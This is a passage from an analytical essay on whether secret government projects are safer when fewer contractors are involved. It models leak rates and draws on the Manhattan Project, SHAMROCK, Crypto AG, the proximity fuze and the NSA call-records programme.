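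Suppose there are ten identical firms for which c/v is 0.2. They will accept a 20% chance of exposure, which is also the best level for the group. If secrecy instead costs one firm twice as much as it costs the others, that firm will accept a 40% chance. The other nine will do the same, because any extra effort from them would be wasted, like extra height on the city wall in the previous section. The best level for the group would be 22%, the average of the ten ratios.

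The other problem is that the model leaves out the customer, who often has the most to lose. If the government would lose 90 times as much as any one firm, the best chance of exposure for everyone combined is about 2%, but ten identical firms would still stop reducing it at 20%. This gap doesn't come from differences between the firms, and it would remain if there were only one.

When firms fail independently, every firm's risk counts, not just the weakest firm's, and care by one firm does less to protect the secret if the others are careless. If a glassmaker lowers its exposure rate by one percentage point, the chance of keeping the secret for five years rises by 4.6 percentage points in the project that uses only the two best firms, but by only 0.2 in the project that uses all ten. A manager who expects the secret to come out anyway has little reason to pay for better security.

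In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied incentives of this kind, beginning with airlines. They found that when firms are identical, there are often two stable outcomes, one where every firm invests in protection and one where none does. In some situations, a firm's incentive to invest approaches zero as more of the others go unprotected. A second paper by Heal and Kunreuther covers firms that differ and a disaster that can happen only once, which is closer to the position of contractors sharing a secret. It gives the conditions for "tipping", where a change by some firms leads the rest to follow. Organisers who can identify those firms might therefore not have to pay every firm to be careful.

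Concentration probably gives firms a stronger incentive to protect the secret. If the project comes to light and the government cancels it, a glassmaker with 30% of the market stands to lose a very large order, worth fifteen times what a glassmaker with 2% would lose, while a vault costs both firms about the same.

### Rules that apply to every contractor

A customer can set a minimum standard of secrecy and refuse to deal with firms that fall short. Varian's analysis supports this approach. He finds that when security depends on the weakest link, making firms pay for the damage they cause is not generally enough to get the right amount of effort. A standard of "due care" works, with a firm liable only if it fell below the standard. Each firm's best course is then to meet the standard if all the others do.

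The US government has run something similar since 1993, when an executive order replaced several agencies' separate schemes with a single National Industrial Security Program. Its rules, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), require contractors to protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the executive branch's.

A firm cannot apply to join. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it, and neither the firm nor its employees may see anything classified until the government has approved it. The firm needs a record of lawful conduct and must not be under too much foreign influence. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of watching for insider threats must all hold clearances themselves. This order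 of events suits a secret project, because the government can reject a careless firm before telling it anything. (The process may attract some attention, however. A contractor may not advertise its clearance, but it may advertise jobs that require one, and people might wonder why a glassmaker needs furnace engineers with security clearances.)

Once a firm is cleared, the rules cover most parts of its secrecy culture. It must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has done so. It must report suspicious contacts with its staff, and any damaging information about a cleared employee that goes beyond rumour. Contractors and subcontractors must report each other if they learn that one of them may be unable to protect classified information. Each firm must also draw up a graduated scale of penalties for employees who break the rules. If a firm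 proves unable or unwilling to protect secrets, the government can revoke its clearance.

Such rules ought to help most when organisers have no choice about which firms to use. Suppose the rules cut the leak rates of the four leakiest glassmakers from 8 and 16% a year to 4%. A project that needed only six firms would gain nothing, because it would not use those four. If a project needed all ten, its chance of staying hidden for five years would rise from 5% to 22%.

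It is hard to tell whether the rules achieve anything like this. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, examined the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared contractors. The agency is responsible for more than 12,500 facilities and had 479 people for the work in fiscal year 2025. It recorded 815 security violations that were open at some time during that year, or about one for every fifteen facilities. This figure doesn't measure how often secrets were exposed. Most of the violations were contractors' reports that classified information had turned up on an unclassified computer system, and most such accidents presumably expose nothing. The figure also excludes anything that nobody noticed.

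The agency may be missing many vulnerabilities, since GAO found that it carries out fewer than 40% of its required inspections. Agency officials said that for every year an inspection was late, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. The agency asked for several hundred more staff in 2023, but by September 2025 the Pentagon had not acted on any of the agency's proposed options.

This shortage would not necessarily affect a single secret project. A determined government could inspect thirty glassmakers constantly, and the Secretary of Defense can remove special access programmes from the agency's oversight and arrange for others to oversee them. The difficulty of inspection becomes a strong argument for using fewer firms only when the project would otherwise involve hundreds, or when the inspectors would have to be told the secret.

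Inspection also has limits that more inspectors would not remove. TRW was a government contractor with a cleared workforce, and Boyce said the project's security manager sometimes joined the drinking. In *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, Hannah and Robertson (2015) found that employees at two high-tech firms often broke confidentiality rules that got in the way of their work, or followed them only in part. The same rule may disrupt one firm's work much more than another's, so uniform rules will probably narrow the differences between firms but not remove them.

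The rules could still make the large glassmaker, with 60% of the capacity, the better choice. If the government could force its exposure rate down from 16% to 4%, the chance of keeping the secret for five years would rise from 45% to 82%, well above the 50% offered by six careful firms. But the government enforces the rules by threatening to withdraw its work, and it cannot easily do that to a firm it cannot replace. The regulations even let a contractor whose clearance the government has invalidated continue its existing classified contracts if the agency that placed them agrees, though it may not bid for new ones.

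## The Manhattan Project: few main contractors, many suppliers

In the autumn of 1942, General Leslie Groves had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project, the US government's programme to build an atomic bomb. He believed that only the chemical company DuPont could produce the plutonium for it. The other possible explosive was uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. The project pursued both at once, so it needed many other companies too.

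The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a vast industrial effort that stayed secret. It is also the best historical test of the strong version of Premise 1, in which the firms supplying the capacity must know what it is for.

### Who did the work

The Manhattan District, the Army's organisation for the project, hired companies to design, build and run its plants. Three plants took about 70% of the money, going by the cost breakdown Ord gives. Five companies did most of the work of designing and running those three plants.

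| Plant | Main companies | Share of the project's cost |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers | Kellex (design), Union Carbide (operation) | 26% |
| Y-12 at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium with electromagnets | Stone & Webster (design and construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) | 24% |
| Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium | DuPont (design, construction and operation) | 20% |

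The Army had originally wanted even fewer main contractors. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account better known as the Smyth Report, it chose Stone & Webster in 1942 as the engineering and construction firm for the entire project. By October, it was clear that the parts of the work were too far apart and too technically complicated for one company to manage at the necessary speed, so the Army transferred the plutonium plants from Stone & Webster to DuPont.

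The tier below these five made specialised equipment. The National Archives' *Manhattan Engineering District Project Records* lists separate Oak Ridge office files on Allis-Chalmers, Chapman Valve, General Electric, National Carbon and Westinghouse. The next tier supplied lumber, steel, transformers and thousands of other things. The Manhattan District's official history (1947), in its volume on priorities, puts deliveries to Tennessee alone at more than 55,000 railway carloads.

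Histories of the project tend to list the main contractors without counting the rest, but there were probably hundreds of firms at least. For steel alone, the War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, issued about 1,200 directives telling mills and foundries to put the project's orders first. Many of the directives must have gone to the same mills.

### Which firms knew the purpose

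All five companies in the table had staff who knew the project's purpose, but not many. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District from August 1943, said in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, that "only the key people knew what we were doing". When the Secretary of War visited Oak Ridge in the spring of 1945, Nichols gave a party for the key people from Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide and the laboratories, and he remembered perhaps twenty to twenty-five guests. At its peak, Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents, and another 40,000 people came in every day.

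Most of the others knew they were working on a secret project but not what it was. Tennessee Eastman trained local people, mostly young women with less than an eighth-grade education on average, to operate the controls at Y-12. During training they learned a cover story, for example that the plant made a gasoline catalyst that would extend the range of bombers. The Army classified the cover story to make it look like the real secret.

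Compartmentalisation didn't slow this plant down. Nichols claimed that the operators produced more than the scientists who had started up the machines, because operators just turned the knob when the needle moved, while scientists tried to work out why it had moved and fiddled with the machines.

It was harder to hide the purpose from companies that handled uranium. Edgar Sengier, who ran a Belgian company with a very rich mine in the Congo, had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of ore to a warehouse on Staten Island before the Army sought any. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), Nichols was careful to reveal little when he came to buy it, but Sengier already had a good idea of what the Army wanted it for. In April 1942 three scientists asked the chemical company Mallinckrodt to make extremely pure uranium compounds for a top-secret project,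 and a chemist who had read the physics journals of 1939 could have guessed the project's purpose.

A reasonable guess is that the government trusted ten to twenty firms, counting the five main contractors, the uranium companies and the makers of the most unusual equipment. It also had to trust the laboratories, parts of the War Department and, until 1945, six members of Congress. The project was therefore much less concentrated than its reputation for central control might suggest, but the trusted firms were few compared with its suppliers.

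### Why Groves wanted one firm for plutonium

Groves said he chose DuPont for its ability. In the extracts from his memoir in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), he concluded that it was the only firm that could handle all three phases of the plutonium work. DuPont was unusual in designing, building and running its own plants. Some scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which did the plutonium research, told him they could design and build the plant themselves with fifty to a hundred junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this absurd for a site that would need 45,000 construction workers.

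Giving DuPont complete control also simplified administration. OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a profile from the US Department of Energy, notes that the firm insisted on this control, which suited Groves and Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, because they did not have to coordinate a joint effort between university researchers and industry.

Secrecy doesn't appear among these reasons. Groves wrote that the project was too urgent for detailed security checks before negotiations, and that he relied instead on "the discretion and patriotism of American industry". If he had been choosing firms for their discretion, he would probably have investigated DuPont before telling it anything. Using one firm as designer, builder and operator probably did help secrecy, because drawings didn't have to pass between separate companies, but this seems to have been a side effect.

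DuPont was reluctant to join the project, and before agreeing it sent some of its best engineers to Chicago for a week to review the research. They estimated that regular production in 1945 was unlikely. If DuPont had then refused, its executives and a group of its engineers would have known the secret without being part of the project.

DuPont limited how many people it told. Its head of design, Tom Gary, recalled in an interview from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the chief engineer told him and a colleague one afternoon that they were taking a train to Washington the next morning. The chief engineer didn't know why either. When the board voted on the contract, papers explaining its purpose lay face down on the table. The company's president warned the directors that the hazards could nearly destroy the firm, and said they could read the papers if they wished. According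 to Groves, every director voted for the contract and none turned the papers over.

The company then put all its project work into TNX, a new division of its Explosives Department. It isolated the work there for both security and administrative reasons, according to OSTI's profile. DuPont was running many explosives plants for the Army, so another secret job in that department would not have seemed strange. The isolation was incomplete, however, because DuPont's separate Engineering Department managed construction, as it did for all the company's plants. M. W. Kellogg, the engineering company behind the K-25 design, went further and created a separate corporation, Kellex, whose final letter stood for secret. Kellex moved into the Woolworth Building in New York and had nearly 3,700 employees in 1944.

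In both companies, the people who knew the secret worked in one part of the firm, and most other employees could know no more than outsiders. A large company therefore does not necessarily have to trust many people with a secret. This weakens the worry that a dominant glassmaker would be prone to leaks because of its size, provided that it can separate the people who do the secret work from the rest of its staff.

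Even so, working with a large, cautious company created paperwork. DuPont, which critics had attacked as a war profiteer after the First World War, wanted copies of the Army's legal authority for its files. Nichols recalled that this request led the Army to discover that it had been signing contracts for almost two years without the proper authority. In April 1944 the Under Secretary of War delegated that authority to Groves, backdated to September 1942. Insurance would have been a bigger problem. In another passage of the memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial painters*, Groves explained that ordinary cover would have endangered security, and that no group of insurers could have priced such hazards even if he had told them everything. The government carried the risk itself, so it didn't have to trust insurance companies with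 the secret.

### A small share of the economy

Ord puts the Manhattan Project's total cost at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, and its peak workforce at a little over 125,000 people in June 1944. Because many workers left and were replaced, around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Oak Ridge accounted for 60% of the cost.

The Manhattan Project used a small share of American capacity. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of GDP, and the whole project cost as much as nine days of the war. At its peak it employed about one in every 500 working Americans. Because the project was so small relative to the economy, its secrecy is weak evidence that a government could hide one that needed 60% of an industry.

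But the 0.4% is an average over the whole economy, and the project's demand for some inputs was far greater:

- In the spring of 1944 its orders tied up the entire American industry that made bellows, which are flexible metal tubes.
- In the summer of 1944 it reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company, a valve maker in Ohio.
- For about a year it scheduled virtually everything that the Thordarson Electric Company of Chicago produced.
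- It borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12, because the copper would have had to come from other war programmes.

The project used nearly all of the bellows industry's capacity, though the industry was tiny. The Manhattan District placed a representative in the main bellows company's plant for eight months to speed up production. Nothing in its history suggests that the company learned what the bellows were for. Thordarson seems to have been thoroughly confused. More than a hundred of its orders carried the highest priority rating, AAA, and each of the project's contractors insisted that its own job was the most important in the war. The government division Thordarson reported to knew nothing about any of it.

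The strong version of Premise 1 therefore looks false for ordinary components. A project can take nearly all of an industry's output without trusting the industry with its secret, if the product reveals little about the project's purpose. Uranium had very few uses, unlike bellows and transformers, so the uranium firms were the suppliers most likely to learn the secret. Some other suppliers may also have guessed it; the official history is a poor guide to what people privately suspected.

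The organisers also had to hide the project's purpose from the agencies that allocated materials. The War Production Board normally demanded a detailed justification for each AAA rating. The Manhattan District could not give one without revealing the project, so it obtained the power to issue the ratings itself, the only such delegation the board ever made. Over five months from October 1944, the District accounted for 41% of the value of all AAA orders in the country. It had at first accepted a lower rating for the project as a whole, the same as other war construction, partly because that attracted less attention.

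This secrecy sometimes worked against the project. When natural gas ran short in the winter of 1944–45, the board cut off factories according to their importance to the war. The Manhattan District found that several of its essential suppliers ranked too low because nobody had emphasised their connection with the project.

### How 1,500 leaks left the secret intact

The project leaked constantly. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the official history's security volume, which records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943. It also records about 200 suspected cases of sabotage and about 100 of espionage. (The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) calls the espionage cases confirmed, but the history's own word is "suspected".)

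Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached sermons that compared the energy in uranium-235 with the infinitely greater power of God. Investigators traced the comparison to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

Ord calculates that the project took about 220,000 person-years of work. Dividing 1,500 cases by that number gives about 0.7 leaks per 100 person-years. The true rate was probably higher, because the count starts a year after Groves took over and leaves out leaks that nobody noticed. But some of the people who let information slip, such as the clergymen, didn't work for the project.

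Grimes's rate of exposure, 4.09 per million person-years, is about 1,700 times lower. The two figures come from different organisations and measure different things, so the exact ratio means little. The project's own leaks give a better measure. None of the roughly 1,500 revealed the bomb to the American public, and neither Germany nor Japan appears to have learned of it from them. If each leak had independently had more than about a one in 500 chance of exposing the secret, the chance that none would expose it would have been less than 5%. Individually, such leaks were therefore nearly harmless, presumably because most of the people responsible knew only a fragment of the secret.

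The official history attributes people's silence more to loyalty than to fear. Investigators usually reprimanded an employee who broke the rules, explained that the Espionage Act might apply and warned him not to do it again. The history gives the grounds for protecting information as "largely patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the advantage of surprising the enemy. This explanation is plausible and fits Groves's confidence in American industry, but it comes from the people who ran the security programme, and they misjudged its results. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page from the same history, which claims that prompt action had prevented spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information.

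The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, links the project's rapid growth in 1942 with weaker security. It mentions the numerous contracts with industrial firms, the tens of thousands of new workers and the complex organisations that ran the plants. Because all of these grew together, the history can't be used to separate the effect of more firms from the effect of more people, as Premise 2 requires. It does identify one problem with having many sites, which is that their wide dispersal made it very difficult to apply the same procedures everywhere. The Manhattan District eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices, from New York to Pasadena.

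The project's success in keeping the secret from the public is only modest evidence that firms add little risk. Suppose that 10,000 people knew the secret for three years, that each was as likely to leak it as Grimes estimates, and that fifteen firms were trusted with it. If each firm added a risk of 0.1% a year, the secret had about an 85% chance of surviving. If each added 2% a year, it had about a 36% chance. The project's success is therefore a little over twice as likely on the first assumption as on the second.

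### Where the spies worked

The Soviet Union did learn a great deal about the project. Names missing from physics journals had led it to guess that an American bomb project existed, and spies supplied what it could not guess. According to Ord, Soviet scientists learned through espionage in 1943 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, and that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The second discovery corrected a mistake that had made such reactors seem out of reach. The project was therefore exposed to one government but stayed hidden from others and from the public.

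The best-known spies worked mostly at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British scientists, first worked in New York on the gaseous diffusion process for K-25 and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also worked there. George Koval, a soldier whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Dayton, Ohio.

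None of these four worked for an industrial contractor. Historians working from notes on KGB files have also named Russell McNutt, an engineer at Kellex, as a Soviet source. If they are right, at least one main contractor employed a spy. Even then, the most damaging known losses came from the laboratories, not from the long chain of suppliers.

Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost, but Ord cites an estimate that between a third and a half of the project's 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked there. They needed to understand how the bomb worked to design it. Despite Groves's misgivings, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where they discussed problems from across the laboratory. Fuchs, who worked there, could report on the design of the plutonium bomb, whereas a clerk who stole every document at Thordarson would have learned only about transformers.

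The laboratories also had less freedom to choose people for their discretion. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have links with the Communist Party, and offered replacing him as one option. Groves ordered his clearance the next month because he was "absolutely essential to the project". No good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer was a spy, but the decision shows that scientific talent could be as hard to replace as DuPont. British scientists were also hard to replace. According to the Department of Energy's history *The Manhattan Project*, Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to join the work. The project therefore relied partly on the British government's judgement of who could be trusted, including its decision to clear Fuchs.

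The evidence suggests that the weak point was the shared laboratories rather than the number of firms, but there are two reasons for caution. Historians know most about spies whose reports mattered to Moscow, so a spy at an obscure valve company might have escaped notice. And Soviet intelligence presumably looked for sources where the knowledge was, so a project that spread its design work over several firms might have had spies in all of them, though each would have had less to steal. Bringing the design work together in one laboratory reduced the number of institutions that could lose the most important secrets, but it also let one spy obtain a large part of them, which the argument for concentration leaves out.

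The number of known spies also suggests that Grimes's rate is too low for a project hiding from a capable intelligence service. Four known spies in 220,000 person-years is about 18 per million person-years, more than four times his figure. Counting only the 10,000 scientists over three years gives about 130 per million. Both estimates leave out unidentified spies, and there were certainly others, because the Soviets were receiving reports on plutonium before Hall or Greenglass reached Los Alamos.

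### Secrecy in wartime

Nichols did not think a government could repeat the Manhattan Project's secrecy in peacetime. He told his interviewer that it might be able to hide a few tens of millions of dollars, but probably not hundreds of millions, and added that "you should not be permitted to". By Ord's conversion, $100 million then was worth about $1.6 billion in 2016 dollars.

He gave reasons besides the workforce's patriotism. The project's money was part of a much larger War Department appropriation, under headings such as "Expediting Production", where few people would notice it. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began investigating the project, President Roosevelt asked Truman to leave it alone, according to Nichols. Some members of Congress questioned the spending in the spring of 1945, and the Army satisfied them with a visit to Oak Ridge and a secret hearing. In peacetime,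 Congress might have asked sooner and been harder to satisfy.

This is one participant's opinion, and he had no peacetime project of the same size to compare with his own. But the suppliers' experience supports him. When a factory received an urgent, unexplained order from the Army in 1944, the war was an obvious explanation. The War Production Board could also make the factory put that order ahead of everyone else's, whether or not its managers knew what they were making.

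## Other secret programmes with few or many companies

In the Manhattan Project, the number of firms and the number of people grew together. Five other secret programmes varied more in how many institutions they needed. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave American intelligence copies of international telegrams under Project SHAMROCK. Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, sold governments cipher machines whose messages its owners could read. The wartime proximity fuze, a small radio that set off a shell or bomb near its target, occupied a large part of the American electronics industry. After 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' telephone calls from several carriers, but Qwest refused to provide them. Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that developed biological weapons behind a civilian front, had many sites but only one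 employer.

| Programme | Institutions it relied on | Share of the industry | Time hidden, and from whom | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Three companies with ten offices, the NSA and later the CIA | Two of the companies carried about 70% of international telegraph traffic | 30 years, from the public and most of Congress | CIA records led Senate investigators to it in 1975 |
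| Crypto AG | One manufacturer and at least eight partners | Unknown | 50 years from the public, though customers had suspicions | Journalists obtained CIA and German histories by 2020 |
| Proximity fuze | Five main manufacturers and perhaps 110 plants | About 25% of electronics and 75% of plastics moulding | About two years from the Soviet Union; apparently until the end of the war from Germany and Japan | An Army inspector gave a fuze to a Soviet officer in 1944 |
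| Telephone records | Reportedly three carriers, plus Qwest, which refused | Probably most American telephone customers | More than four years, from the public | Unnamed sources told USA Today in 2006 |
| Biopreparat | One state organisation with about forty sites | No market to measure | About fifteen years, from Western governments | An institute director defected in 1989 |

The cases in this table are more useful for tracing how each secret escaped than for comparing risk. They can't be used to calculate how much safer three companies are than thirty, since all five programmes were exposed, and SHAMROCK and Crypto AG are famous partly because they lasted so long. The argument for concentration assumes that much of the danger comes from the firms, but no employee of a private company clearly caused the exposure in any of the five cases.

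### How three telegraph companies kept quiet for thirty years

Wartime censorship had given the Army access to international telegrams. In August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the telegraph companies to let it keep seeing those of foreign governments. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the report of a Senate investigation, an official at ITT "very definitely and finally" refused. The representatives then persuaded Western Union to take part, returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT's president agreed to take part, provided that the Attorney General did not find the programme illegal, and RCA joined soon after.

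The small number of companies probably helped the Army here, since a company that knows it is the only one of three still refusing will find it awkward to hold out. But the Army also had little choice about including both RCA and ITT, which together carried about 70% of the traffic.

The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part. The executives feared prosecution and the communications workers' union, which routinely reported even minor rule violations, so they told almost nobody. According to an Army letter of March 1946, two or three people in each company knew.

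RCA limited the number of people who knew by handing over more than the Army had asked for. It gave the government the tapes of all its messages, and government staff sorted them. The House Committee on Government Operations' report *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* quotes Sidney Sparks, a former RCA executive, as saying that if RCA had put special connections on particular lines or picked out particular tapes, "everybody and his brother" would have known what it was doing and why.

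Western Union, by contrast, supplied only certain foreign traffic and insisted that its own employees pick out the telegrams and film them. The filming machine stood in the transmission room, where executives who had never heard of the arrangement repeatedly found it. One remembered finding it in about 1965, while NSA documents record that a vice-president did so in February 1968. Company officials found it again in 1972 and stopped the copying. RCA and ITT continued until the Secretary of Defense ended the programme in May 1975.

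This comparison is useful because the companies worked for the same customer, at the same time and under the same law. The two that gave up nearly all their traffic needed less help from their own staff than the one that gave up a little. Taking a larger share of capacity can therefore make a secret easier to keep within each firm, if it means the firm doesn't have to treat some of its work differently. The discoveries at Western Union also show a drawback of telling very few people. When those people move on, their successors may discover the secret by accident, without having been vetted or asked to keep it.

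None of these executives went to the press. SHAMROCK came out through the CIA, which had only a minor part in it. In 1966 the NSA wanted a place in New York to copy magnetic tapes, so that its couriers would not have to take them to Maryland and back every day. The CIA rented an office in Manhattan for this, posing as a company that processed television tape. It withdrew in 1973 after its general counsel objected.

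The CIA's director had meanwhile ordered employees to report past abuses, and their recollections filled about 800 pages. According to Snider's *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, this collection reached the Church Committee in May 1975. Snider was one of the two staff members investigating the NSA, and they had made no progress. The retired NSA employees they interviewed knew nothing about surveillance of Americans, because the agency had divided up its work so thoroughly. The CIA's collection mentioned the New York office, and Snider began asking about it. Newspapers published parts of the story that summer, one of them after a leak that probably came from the committee's staff. In November Senator Frank Church read out a report naming the companies, despite President Ford's objections.

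This is good evidence for Premise 2. The CIA probably added few people who knew the secret and did little more than rent an office, but it brought its own lawyers, its own files and a director with his own reasons for collecting embarrassing information. However, this added risk came from a government agency rather than a company.

The three companies took part in SHAMROCK for a total of about 86 company-years without exposing it. This puts a loose upper limit on h, the yearly risk of exposure through a firm's own failures. The chance of such a record would be 18% if each company had an h of 2%, and 92% if h were 0.1%. An h above about 3.5% would be hard to reconcile with the record, but people remember SHAMROCK partly because it lasted, so even this limit may be too low for companies in general.

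An earlier programme was also disclosed from the government's side. From 1919 to 1929, a codebreaking office in New York called the Black Chamber obtained telegrams with the consent of the presidents of Western Union and Postal Telegraph, according to its chief, Herbert Yardley. Those two companies carried almost all telegrams in and out of the country. Yardley lost his job when a new Secretary of State closed the office, and in 1931 he published a best-selling book about it. He left the companies out of the book and named them only in a letter to his publisher.

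### One manufacturer with many partners

Crypto AG looks like the most concentrated case, since the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, needed to control only one manufacturer. They bought it in 1970 from its founder, Boris Hagelin, who had been cooperating with American intelligence since the early 1950s. The NSA designed weaknesses into the company's machines, and friendly governments received secure versions. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, bases its account on the two agencies' internal histories. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment over the years. The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and only one member of the board set up after the purchase knew of the CIA's involvement.

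But the secret extended to at least eight trusted institutions besides Crypto AG. In addition to the CIA and the BND, the NSA and the German cipher authority had to know about it. Siemens advised on the designs, and Motorola developed products after its chief executive learned that the work was for American intelligence. Swedish intelligence knew from early on and later found the mathematician who ran the rigging from inside the company. Swiss intelligence learned the truth in 1993. Other European services knew part of the secret.

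The owners also used lawyers and trustees whom they did not fully trust. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* explains how several layers of ownership hid the real owners from them. The Liechtenstein law firm believed that a German trust company was behind the purchase. The trust company thought the owner was the German federal property administration, which was acting as cover for the BND. Each knew that it was helping to hide something, but neither knew about the CIA, so neither could have exposed the whole operation.

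Keeping the engineers uninformed was harder, because anyone who develops cipher machines may notice that they are weak, whereas a clerk can hand over a reel of tape without understanding why. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the machines in Damascus without permission, and the chief executive fired him. The CIA was furious, because it wanted him quiet and on the payroll. A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. Managers noticed only after fifty machines containing it had been made, and they sold those machines to banks.

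The operation also survived serious leaks. In 1986 President Reagan described the contents of Libyan messages so exactly that Iran, which knew that Libya used Crypto AG's machines, became more worried about its own. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Buehler, and held him for nine months. He had not known about the CIA's role, but he began to suspect it and talked to journalists. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun described some of the company's dealings with the NSA. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost at once. The Soviet Union and China had never been customers, because they already suspected the company's Western ties.

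The full story came out in February 2020, after journalists obtained the agencies' histories. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial translation of a parliamentary inquiry, the press had German documents and a version of the CIA's history that the Germans had received in about 2005. The BND had sold its share in 1993, partly because it feared exposure, but it continued to hold papers that could reveal the operation. Nobody has publicly identified the journalists' source, and the documents may not have come from the German government.

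The Swiss inquiry also showed that an agency can know about a secret operation without its government knowing. Only the successive heads of Swiss foreign intelligence and at most two other employees knew about the operation. The country's defence ministers did not learn of it until 2019.

Crypto AG is weaker evidence for concentration than it seems, because the organisers helped create the concentration they benefited from. In the 1960s the CIA paid the company for "marketing" so that it would win governments' business over newer rivals. After the BND left, the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption firm and supported a third. SecurityWeek reported the historian Erich Schmidt-Eenboom's view that the CIA bought up rivals to give Crypto AG a "quasi-monopoly". Buying a rival may stop customers from finding a secure alternative, but it also adds another company whose managers might have to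 be trusted. Crypto AG's market share is unclear. The often-quoted 40% refers to its share, at times including the 1980s, of the foreign-government messages that the NSA decoded.

### A quarter of the electronics industry

The proximity fuze is the only one of the five cases that resembles the glass project in using both a large share of manufacturing capacity and many manufacturers. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a short history, repeats a claim that the fuze used about 25% of America's electronics manufacturing capacity and 75% of its plastics-moulding capacity. The claim comes from a biographical essay about one of the fuze's developers, so both figures are approximate. Industry had produced about 22 million fuzes by the end of the war.

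The fuze's five main suppliers were Crosley, RCA, Eastman Kodak, McQuay-Norris and Sylvania. Crosley employed 10,000 people and made 24% of all the fuzes, according to NavWeaps. More than 2,000 other firms supplied parts and materials. Engines of Innovation, a consultancy, says that 110 plants took part and that neither Germany nor Japan knew about the fuze. It also says there were more than a million workers, which is improbable, so its count of plants may be unreliable too.

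Like the Manhattan Project's bellows maker, a firm that moulded plastic cases or made small radio tubes didn't need to know what they were for. But somebody who assembled and tested complete fuzes could see that they contained a radio and a detonator. The laboratory that developed fuzes for bombs and rockets was also very informal. NIST quotes one recollection that "nobody knew who was in charge and nobody cared", and people got whatever help or equipment they asked for, with no questions asked.

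If all 110 plants had been trusted with the secret for three years, each with an h of 2%, the chance of hiding the fuze from Germany and Japan until the end of the war would have been about one in 700. Since neither country seems to have understood the fuze in time to counter it, either h was well below 2% or far fewer than 110 plants knew enough to expose it, and probably both.

The Soviet Union obtained the design anyway. Julius Rosenberg, a civilian engineer, inspected contractors' work for the Army Signal Corps, which gave him access to Emerson Radio, a fuze manufacturer. In December 1944 he gave a complete fuze to his Soviet handler, Alexander Feklisov. The Army dismissed Rosenberg a few weeks later for having belonged to the Communist Party, and Emerson then hired him.

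Rosenberg's role makes the effect of using many firms hard to judge. He was the customer's inspector, and a government that spreads an order over more factories needs more inspectors, each of whom may visit several factories. But a single large factory would have needed inspectors too. It mattered more that one finished fuze contained nearly the whole design. A spy at any factory that assembled fuzes could steal a finished one, whereas a spy at one of the Manhattan Project's suppliers could not steal a bomb. Extra firms are therefore much more dangerous when each has a complete copy of the secret.

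### The carrier that refused

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of who called whom in the United States. USA Today revealed this in May 2006, naming AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth as participants and Qwest as the company that had declined. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that those two had contracted with the NSA, so the number of companies that took part is uncertain. Documentary proof became public only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its records.

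Qwest had about 14 million local customers, while the newspaper put the other three companies' total at over 200 million. The NSA could therefore manage without Qwest, unlike the Army in 1945, which needed ITT. After the report appeared, a lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said Nacchio had refused because the government had no warrant and he believed the request was illegal.

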